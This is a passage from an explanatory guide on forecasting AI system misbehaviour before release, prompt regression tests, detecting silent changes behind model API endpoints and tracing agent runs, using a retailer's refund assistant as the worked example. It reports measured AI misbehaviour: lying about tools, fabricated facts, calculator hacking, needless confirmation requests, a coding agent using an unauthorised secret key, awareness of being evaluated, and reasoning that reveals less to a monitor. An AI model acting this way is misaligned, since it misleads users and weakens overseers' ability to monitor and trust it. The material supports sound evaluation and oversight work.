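4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the instructions to the graders, and count how often each kind occurs. Those rates are the forecast, which the developer can publish.
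5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for a simulation in which model X replies to the opening parts of conversations that users had with model Y. They forecast that the later rate of a misbehaviour in real use, *r*(X), will be close to its rate in the simulation, *r*(X → Y). The simulation covers only one reply, so it leaves out how users react to the new model. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in OpenAI's early experiments.

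Real conversations also contain fewer signs of a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in that experiment, whereas in a real forecast the candidate model continues another model's. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style remains detectable even after a different model rewrites the last nine messages.

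OpenAI has published forecasts made this way. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies would violate the company's harassment policy. The estimate leaves out safeguards outside the model, so OpenAI expected the rate in use to be lower. That makes the forecast hard for outsiders to check, because a rate of 0.02% in use could mean that the safeguards worked or that the forecast was almost three times too high. To make it checkable, OpenAI would have to forecast the behaviour of the whole system or measure the replies before the safeguards act on them.

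### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues measure accuracy with the symmetric multiplicative error. For a forecast rate *p* and an observed rate *q*:

error = max(*p*/*q*, *q*/*p*)

The error is the larger of the forecast and true rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 in 100,000 both have an error of 1.5. Ratios suit rare behaviours because a forecast of 1 in 100,000 is badly wrong if the true rate is 20 in 100,000, although the difference is only 0.019 percentage points. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so the researchers estimate each rate as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of cases found among *N* replies.

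The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Its 20 categories of misbehaviour included disallowed content, such as hate, and deceptive behaviour, such as lying about tools. GPT-5 was the grader. The data excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the results may not hold for a company's use of the same models.

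For each new model, they asked whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, including those with no challenging prompts, the simulation was right for 84% of changes that large. For disallowed-content changes of any size, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16 of 27. Because a developer can't know in advance which rates will change a lot, 20 of 27 is probably the better guide to how far to trust a new forecast of disallowed content.

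The predicted rates were also close to the observed rates, with a median error of 1.5. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between the two was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because some behaviours are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

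Repeating the old rates was in fact hard to beat. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). The score penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed counts, so common behaviours have the most influence. Some of the best and worst forecasts show why the average came out even:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error of forecast | Error of repeating the old rate |
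|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation predicted more accurately than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. It predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the old rate could not have done. But it also predicted changes that didn't happen. It forecast that calculator hacking would almost disappear, when in fact it became three times as common. That error is especially worrying because OpenAI already knew about the behaviour and was looking for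 it.

The timing also weakens the evidence. The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team had looked at the real rates by then, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit. But the results above use the April forecasts, and only the March ones were made before release. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either the old rates or the challenging prompts. The team later corrected errors in the baselines, which reduced the simulation's advantage.

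### Where the error comes from

After release, a developer can split the error into two parts by running another simulation, this time with conversations from the new model's own users:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)]

The first bracket is the environment error. Both of its rates use the same model and conversations, so any difference comes from how the simulation runs the model. The second bracket is the prefix error, which arises because people had different conversations with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.4. If the simulation halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the errors cancel out and the forecast matches the actual rate despite both.

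The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software ChatGPT uses. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the fix still has to be tested on later releases.

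Using recent conversations may reduce prefix error. For the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models. OpenAI also changed system prompts during those weeks, so users' requests may not explain all of the variation.

Replay can't reliably reveal failures that are too rare for the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Finding a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations requires tests designed to provoke it, so difficult test suites are worth keeping even though they forecast badly. The search for unknown failures has had little testing. The researchers found that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they established this afterwards, and it is their only example.

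### Agents that use tools

Replaying is harder when the model can act. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent.

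To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model, GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell the difference, though a better judge might have noticed more.

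OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Across 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The flagged behaviour included using a secret access key that the user had not authorised. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

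That check helps, but it can't account for awareness that a model doesn't write down. The monitor also judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, so some of the fall in flags could come from this change. The result still suggests that Astra behaves better than Sol on these tasks, though the reduction in misbehaviour may be less than half.

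### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misalignment in the new replies with those in ChatGPT.

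Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better, compared with 50% by chance. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours was 3.1 rather than 2.5, though that difference could be due to chance.

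Using WildChat, Sheahan and Carroll found prediction errors about 37 times larger for behaviours involving tools and long tasks than for other behaviours. About two thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the sample has little in common with an agent's work. An outside auditor could use WildChat to compare chatbots roughly, but it would be a poor basis for forecasting the behaviour of an assistant that looks up orders and pays refunds.

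### A forecast for the refund assistant

The retailer is in a better position than those outsiders because it has its own refund conversations. Suppose its staff handled refunds by chat before the assistant existed. The retailer draws 5,000 of these chats at random from the past month, removes customers' personal details and cuts each chat off just before the staff member's decision. The assistant then writes the next message, using the same prompt, harness and search index that it will use with customers.

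The order lookup has to return each order as it stood on the day of the chat, and the assistant has to know that date. Otherwise, a purchase that was ten days old at the time may now look too old to return. The refund tool should record the request and return a normal confirmation without paying anyone. Staff then label each decision by the written policy, without seeing what their colleague decided, because the colleague may have been wrong.

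The assistant makes the wrong decision in 70 of 4,700 ordinary returns and 30 of 300 gift returns, or 2% overall. Chance in the choice of chats accounts for a range of roughly 1.6% to 2.4%. The replay itself will also be imperfect, so the retailer needs a wider range. It could borrow OpenAI's median error of 1.5 until it has a record of its own, although half of OpenAI's forecasts missed by more than that and concerned much rarer behaviours. The retailer then writes down its forecast before release:

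| Part of the forecast | What the retailer commits to |
|---|---|
| System | The exact model version, prompt, tools, policy index and settings used in the replay |
| Conversations | All refund conversations in the first four weeks |
| Wrong decision | Paying a refund that the policy rules out, or refusing one that it allows |
| Ordinary returns | 1.5% wrong (range 1.0–2.3%) |
| Gift returns | 10% wrong (range 6.7–15%) |
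| All returns | 2% wrong (range 1.3–3%), if gifts stay at 6% of conversations |
| Check | Staff label a random sample of live conversations with the same written guide |
| Miss | Any of the three rates falls outside its range |
| Not covered | Failures rarer than about 1 in 1,700 conversations; what happens when a customer disputes the decision |

Forecasting separate rates for gift returns and ordinary returns helps the retailer work out why a forecast was wrong. If gift returns rose to 20% of conversations, as in the earlier holiday example, the overall forecast would fail but the two separate forecasts would hold, and the retailer would know that its customers' requests had changed. But the forecast ranges are too wide to catch small faults, such as the one that raised the overall rate from 2% to 2.24%.

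A failure that occurs in 1 of every 1,700 conversations has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 5,000 replays. In a week with 100,000 conversations, it would still affect about 60 customers. The retailer should write tests that provoke expensive failures, such as refunding the same order twice.

In the old chats, staff also asked for details such as the purchase date. The assistant might never have asked for them, and the replay would hide that mistake. The retailer can reduce this problem by first giving the assistant to a few customers and then repeating the replay with the assistant's own conversations.

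### Why each prompt change needs its own test

The forecast applies to one version of the system, and even a sensible-looking addition to the prompt can make it outdated. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general rules to the prompts of two small open models and tested each on three tasks with 30 cases per task. With these rules, Qwen 2.5 rose from 4 to 22 correct cases on a task that required data in a strict format, but fell from 26 to 9 on questions it had to answer from supplied documents with citations. Llama 3 rose from 19 to 22 on the same document questions, so the effect of a prompt change on one model may not carry over to another.

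Commey wrote the prompts and cases himself, and the automatic checks looked for citation markers and expected words but did not verify that each answer was fully supported. The experiment does not show how often prompt changes cause harm in real products. But a drop from 26 to 9 is too large to attribute to chance, and a developer who had tested only the formatting task would have released the change as an improvement.

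A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Commey recommends a fixed set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run every time anyone edits the prompt. For the refund assistant, these might include a gift without a receipt, an order that the lookup can't find, and a customer who says a manager already approved the refund. The cases can be as difficult and unusual as the retailer likes, because the test compares two versions of the assistant rather than estimating how often customers will get a wrong decision.

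The retailer should compare the versions case by case. If the old and new prompts each pass 190 of 200 cases, the new one may still have fixed ten failures and caused ten new ones, perhaps all involving gifts. Each case needs several runs, since the assistant may answer differently by chance. Testing one edit at a time also helps, because improvements from one edit can mask the harm from another.

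A set of 200 cases will catch a collapse like Qwen's but can easily miss a small decline. The 3% drop that Anthropic eventually traced to its length instruction would be six of those cases. For an edit that could affect most conversations, such as a new rule about how to read the returns policy, the retailer should also replay the 5,000 chats and write a new forecast.

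## Checking that the system in use is the one that was tested

The forecast for the refund assistant applies only while the assistant matches the version the retailer tested. The retailer can track its own edits to the prompt, but the provider's changes are harder to notice because the assistant keeps sending requests to the same address under the same model name.

### Why a model name doesn't identify a system

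Providers usually offer both dated and floating names for their models. A dated name, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, should always refer to one fixed version of the model, called a snapshot. A floating name, or alias, such as gpt-4.1, refers to whichever snapshot the provider currently recommends.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine providers and of seven hosts, which are companies that run other companies' models. DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine providers published a list of the snapshot each alias pointed to. Eight published release notes, but only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) documented changes in how an existing model behaved.

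Providers can also redirect more specific names to a different model. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it began answering requests for that model with gemini-3.8-flash. Google documented the switch, and Facchini (2026) came across it while repeating an audit of several models for *Auditing a Moving Target*. In September 2025, Facchini sent gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 a start-up's pitch 5,400 times, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university, and asked how much to invest. A year later, Facchini sent the same prompts to the same dated name. The model favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the gap had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

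So even a dated model name may not guarantee the same behaviour. But the 2025 run didn't log which model the server reported using, so Facchini offers a change in how OpenAI serves the model only as a possible cause.

Several other changes can leave a model's name untouched. A host may quantise a model (store its weights with fewer bits to save memory), which can alter its answers. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision of each model it ran. Hosts also add their own components. For example, Microsoft's Azure by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not apply.

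System prompts can change without notice as well. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Safety claims that have lost their subject

When engineers report a flaw in ordinary software, they name the affected version, and anyone can check whether they are running it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that safety claims about hosted AI lack a version that users can check in this way. A claim that a system is safe has two parts: evaluators found some configuration safe, and people who request the system by name today reach that configuration. If the second part is false, the first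 may still be true, but nobody can tell which system it describes.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested system_fingerprint, the most detailed identifier they could find. OpenAI returns this field with replies from one of its older interfaces and describes it as identifying the configuration that served the request. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers repeatedly sent the same prompt from one account with the same settings, collecting 11,600 fingerprints for each of six model names.

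| Model name | Kind of name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-4.1 | Floating | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Dated | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Floating | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Dated | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dated | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Dated | 37 | 18.8% |

Many of the 163 fingerprints for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 may come from servers that give practically identical answers, but OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the fingerprint depends on. A customer who sees a new fingerprint can't tell a routine change of server from a new model, so the field is of little use as a version number. OpenAI has also marked it as deprecated.

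Seven of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they access is the one in the report. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5 report gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while developers request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. One person did the scoring, but Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before recording a zero, so this finding is probably reliable.

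Better identifiers are technically possible. The model-hosting service Replicate, for example, labels each version with a hash, a short string computed from the version's contents, which changes whenever the contents change.

### The configuration record

The retailer can't make its provider publish hashes, but it can write down everything it knows about its own system. A configuration record is a versioned list of everything that shaped an output. The refund assistant's record might look like this:

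| Field | Entry | How the retailer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | RA-41, in use from 2 November 2026 | Assigned at release |
| Model | Snapshot dated 14 August 2026, requested by its dated name | The provider states it in each reply |
| Host and region | The provider's own service, EU | Address of the requests |
| Numerical precision | Not disclosed | – |
| Serving software and hardware | Not disclosed | – |
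| Provider's filters and added prompts | Not disclosed | – |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2; medium reasoning effort; at most 400 tokens | Sent with every request |
| Prompt | Version 41, with its hash | Source code |
| Harness | Version 3.8; summarises chats longer than 20,000 tokens | Source code |
| Tools | Order lookup 5, with day-first dates; refund tool 2, with a $200 limit | Source code and tool definitions |
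| Retrieved data | Returns policy of 1 October; index built on 1 November | Log of the index build |
| Tests | Replay of 5,000 chats; 200 regression cases | Test reports |
| Probe baseline | Answers to the fixed probes on 2 November | Probe log |

The record should include settings even when they match the provider's defaults, and the assistant should send them explicitly, because defaults can change. For example, Claude Code's default reasoning effort changed in March 2026.

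The entries marked "not disclosed" are useful too, because an empty cell could mean that somebody forgot to fill it in. The undisclosed details can also affect results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that switching the software that ran a model changed its accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on 256 test items. That is a difference of about six items, which is too few to show that one program is better than the other. But without a record of which program ran, nobody could reproduce the outputs exactly.

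Any edit creates a new record number, and staff then decide which tests to repeat. If an engineer rebuilds the search index with a new returns policy, the old replay no longer supports a claim about the assistant's error rate. But if the provider changes something it doesn't disclose, the record stays the same, and the retailer has to look for signs of the change in the model's answers.

### Testing whether an endpoint has changed

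An endpoint is an address at which a provider or host serves a model. Since an unchanged endpoint can answer the same prompt in different ways, one new answer proves nothing. The tester has to compare two collections of answers. Let *P* be the distribution of answers when the retailer tested the assistant and *Q* the distribution now. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed:

H₀: *P* = *Q*

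The tester computes a test statistic, a number that measures how far apart the two collections are. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the tester runs a permutation test: mix the old and new answers together, split them at random into two groups, compute the statistic again, and repeat thousands of times. The *p*-value is the share of these splits in which the groups differ at least as much as the original collections. A small *p*-value is evidence against H₀, but a large one does not prove that the endpoint is unchanged, because the difference may be too small to detect with a sample of that size or may appear only on other prompts.

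The usual 5% significance threshold is too lax for continuous monitoring. A retailer that tested an unchanged endpoint every hour would get about 440 false alarms a year.

### A test that uses token probabilities

Some endpoints return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, along with the text. These log probabilities fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, but they contain far more information than the one token the software picks. Chauvin and colleagues track them by sending the single letter "x" and requesting one token in reply. They repeat this several times in each period, average each token's log probability, and compute

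*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the old and new averages for token *i*, and *n* is the number of tokens. Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.40, −1.60 and −2.30 in the old sample and −0.45, −1.50 and −2.45 in the new one. The differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so *S* is 0.10. A permutation test then shows whether 0.10 is unusual for that endpoint.

Even a one-letter prompt can reveal a change in how a model writes code, because fine-tuning and quantisation usually alter weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts its output probabilities for almost any prompt.

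The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models and compared them with the originals. *S* was higher for a comparison involving an altered model than for one without 91.5% of the time. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, though it was less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year. Repeating a set of algebra questions instead would cost $332 and be slightly worse at detecting changes.

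They then checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose users might expect more stability. That high share partly reflects the sample, because OpenAI and xAI, which mostly serve closed models, accounted for only 33 of the endpoints. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change.

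The true number of changes could be higher because, to avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if *S* rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded 1.0, which means token probabilities had moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. But no provider confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers asked four of them about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

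The main limitation is access. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities.

### A test that uses only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for the other endpoints that relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable reply. At temperature 0, tiny rounding differences determine which token the model returns, so repeated requests produce a mixture of both. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, and then every request returns the same token.

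The test works as follows:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five 50 times to establish a baseline.
3. At each later check, send each prompt three times.
4. For each prompt, add up the differences between the old and new shares of each answer and divide by two. Average the result over the five prompts.

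Suppose a prompt produced "A" and "B" equally often at baseline and now produces "A" three times out of three. The distance is (|0.5 − 1| + |0.5 − 0|)/2 = 0.5. An unchanged model would give three identical answers a quarter of the time, so this result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. An unchanged model would give three identical answers to each of the five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

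In controlled experiments, this test was nearly as accurate as tracking log probabilities. It could also detect a single step of fine-tuning in most cases. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The test doesn't work when a model reasons before it answers and the provider hides the reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token.

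When they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, they detected lasting changes on eight. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which showed that on 29 January 2026 the company began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. This match is good evidence that the test detects real changes, although a complete replacement is the easiest kind to detect.

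### Honest differences between hosts

Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't show whether it was serving the right model to begin with. For open-weight models, a tester can compare the endpoint with a copy of the original model. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that an earlier test of this kind flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models.

A host can run the right model and still produce different text, because it may set its own temperature, discourage repetition or add a default system prompt. The result therefore doesn't show that a third of those hosts were cheating. To allow for these differences, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual null hypothesis with a broader one, called a composite null hypothesis: the answers come from the claimed model under *some* legitimate configuration.

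Their method uses the fact that legitimate settings tend to shift all of a host's replies together. If a host secretly sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model, most replies stay normal and a few stand out. The tester runs the claimed model locally and scores each reply by how improbable its tokens are:

*z* = (surprise of the reply − surprise expected under the claimed model) ÷ standard deviation

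The tester next finds the temperature that brings the average *z* closest to zero, which removes most of the common shift, and counts a reply as unusual if its *z* is still above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the tester runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and finds, for each one, the number of unusual replies that an honest host would exceed in at most 5% of audits. The highest of these numbers becomes the threshold. In the main experiments, the threshold was between five and eight unusual replies out of 200.

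On 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When the researchers simulated hosts that replaced 10% of replies, the test caught at least 69% of them in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost under $0.16. Two earlier tests, which they adjusted to allow for the same legitimate configurations, caught none in the main comparison.

The test's results depend heavily on which configurations are listed as legitimate. When the researchers left out settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. In one setting with long replies, it also almost never detected when a host substituted the previous release of the same model. The company that developed the method also ran the evaluation, and it identified honest hosts partly from the hosts' own descriptions, so it may have mislabelled a few.

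The retailer can't use this test if its provider keeps the weights private, but the same reasoning applies if the retailer moves the refund assistant to another host. If results differ between the hosts, the retailer should ask about settings before accusing anyone of fraud.

### Fixed probes for the refund assistant

A fixed probe is a prompt that the retailer sends on a schedule to see whether the answers have changed. Unlike regression cases, which run when someone at the retailer makes an edit, fixed probes run even when nobody there has changed anything.

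The retailer needs probes at two levels. Endpoint probes, such as border inputs, go straight to the model and are sensitive to small changes. Assistant probes go through the whole system. These could be 30 invented refund requests, each with a test order and a fixed date, that the retailer sends five times a day. One might involve a gift without a receipt, bought 20 days earlier. Comparing the two levels helps to locate a change:

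| Endpoint probes | Assistant probes | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The provider changed something that affects refunds |
| Changed | Same | The provider changed something that doesn't affect these decisions |
| Same | Changed | Something changed in the prompt, harness, tools or policy index |
| Same | Same | No change, or one that the probes can't detect |

Probes often miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic's routing bug began, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even without sticky routing, a customer sending 15 probes a day would have had about an 11% chance each day of reaching a faulty server. A single odd answer would not have triggered an alarm. Finding faults like this requires tests on live traffic.

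A provider could also recognise the probes and treat them differently from other inputs. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some probes, so that others can repeat the test, and keeping the rest private and changing them periodically. If results on the public probes stay stable while results on the private ones shift, the provider may have adapted to the public set.

Only the provider can offer stronger proof. It could use a technique called attestation, in which the model runs inside protected hardware that signs each answer with a key tied to the exact weights and configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis consider attestation suitable for high-stakes regulation, but note that the infrastructure to do it at commercial scale does not yet exist. For a refund assistant, probes are probably enough, since the provider has little reason to deceive this customer.

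### When a change matters

A detected change may be harmless. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues tracked through log probabilities, the tokens' text changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that an older test flagged the same host in every trial because the host's replies lacked a space at the beginning. When they restored the space, the test flagged the host in 21% of trials. Their own test ignored the space, but like the older one it mostly failed to detect 8-bit quantisation, which customers might care about more.

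People can easily mistake a change in a model's behaviour for a decline in its ability. In a well-known early study from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, replied that the researchers had confused changed behaviour with lost capability. For example, the newer GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted such answers as failures even if the code was correct. As Chauvin and colleagues note, the study also compared openly different versions, so it did not show a provider changing a model under a fixed name.

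*Ventor-QTest* (2026) makes the general point that text alone can't show which component changed or whether anyone intended it, and that the change may hurt results, improve them or make no difference. After an alarm, the retailer should therefore run its regression cases and compare the decisions with the old ones. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for this, the probability that a request gets a different outcome from the new version:

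*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the old version's decision on request *x*, and *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*) is the new version's. If 12 of the 200 cases now end differently, *D* is 6%. Nine of those changes might correct earlier errors and three might introduce new ones, so staff have to check each one. *D* also does not count changes in what the assistant tells customers when the decision stays the same, so staff should read some of the replies.

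The assistant can also get worse while the results of every endpoint probe stay the same. Endpoint probes would have missed the bug that erased Claude Code's reasoning, because the bug was in the harness. Assistant probes would have caught it only if they included a session left idle for over an hour. Neither kind of probe detects world drift, such as a new return window that the assistant doesn't know about, unless someone has updated the list of correct answers.

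## Recording what the system does at runtime

Fixed probes show how the refund assistant handles invented requests, but to answer a real customer's complaint, the retailer needs a record of her conversation. It has to record the conversation as it happens, because the order, the policy and the assistant may all change before she complains.

### How a trace works

When a customer's message arrives, the tracing software generates a trace identifier, which is a long random number. It records each step that follows as a span, with its own identifier, a start time, an end time and a set of named fields called attributes. Each span also stores the identifier of its parent, the step that started it. An engineer can use these identifiers to reassemble the spans into a tree, even if different servers recorded them.

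Each program has to pass the identifiers on to the next one, usually in a standard request header. If the refund tool drops them, the payment service still records the payment, but as a separate trace with no visible connection to the chat.

Suppose a customer asks to return a $240 coffee machine that she bought 18 days ago. The assistant can refund up to $200 by itself, so a member of staff has to approve this refund.

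| Span | Parent | Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1. Handle message | – | 0.0–345.2 | The customer asks for a refund on order 58213 |
| 2. Model call | 1 | 0.0–1.2 | The model requests an order lookup and a policy search |
| 3. Order lookup | 1 | 1.2–1.4 | The order service returns the item, price and purchase date |
| 4. Policy search | 1 | 1.4–1.5 | The index returns a passage allowing returns within 30 days |
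| 5. Model call | 1 | 1.5–3.5 | The model requests a refund of $240 |
| 6. Refund tool | 1 | 3.5–344.1 | The tool finds that the amount is over the limit |
| 7. Wait for approval | 6 | 3.5–343.5 | A member of staff approves the refund |
| 8. Pay refund | 6 | 343.5–344.1 | The payment service confirms $240 |
| 9. Model call | 1 | 344.1–345.2 | The model writes the final message |

The trace shows that the customer waited almost six minutes, nearly all of it for the approval. If the assistant had refused her instead, an engineer could check spans 3 and 4 to see whether it had the right date and the right policy. The tree shows which step started which, but not why the model requested a refund in span 5.

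Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, uses a similar structure. It records the wait for permission and the execution of a tool as separate spans. When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the second agent's steps appear under the tool call that started it.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains widely used formats for traces and other operational data. Its conventions for generative AI define common attribute names so engineers can compare records from different programs. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the operation type and the provider for every model call. It requires some other attributes under certain conditions, recommends several more, and makes the rest opt-in.

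| Step | Required or recommended | Off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model requested, model that answered, settings, token counts, conversation identifier if available | Instructions, messages to and from the model, tool definitions |
| Retrieval | Data source | Search query, list of documents found |
| Tool call | Tool name, call identifier, any error | Arguments and result |

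With the default settings, the coffee machine trace would show three model calls, a search and two tool calls, all completed without error. It would leave out the order, the $240 and the policy passage, so a wrongful refusal would look the same as a correct one.

OpenTelemetry does not record content by default because it is often sensitive and too large for many tracing systems. For production, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. Even a team that turns on all recording may not get the text of the retrieved documents, because the conventions specify only each document's identifier and relevance score.

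The conventions are still unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) found everything in that repository still labelled "Development" on 4 December, which means names can change. For example, the older page uses cache_creation in the attribute for tokens written to a cache, while Holloran uses cache_write. A dashboard that queries the old name could show nothing after an update. The retailer should therefore record which version of the conventions each trace follows.

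Programs can also fill the same attribute with different quantities. OpenTelemetry, for example, defines input tokens to include cached ones. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count includes them but Anthropic's doesn't. If a request contains 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of them cached, a program that copies each provider's figure will record 10,000 for OpenAI and 1,000 for Anthropic.

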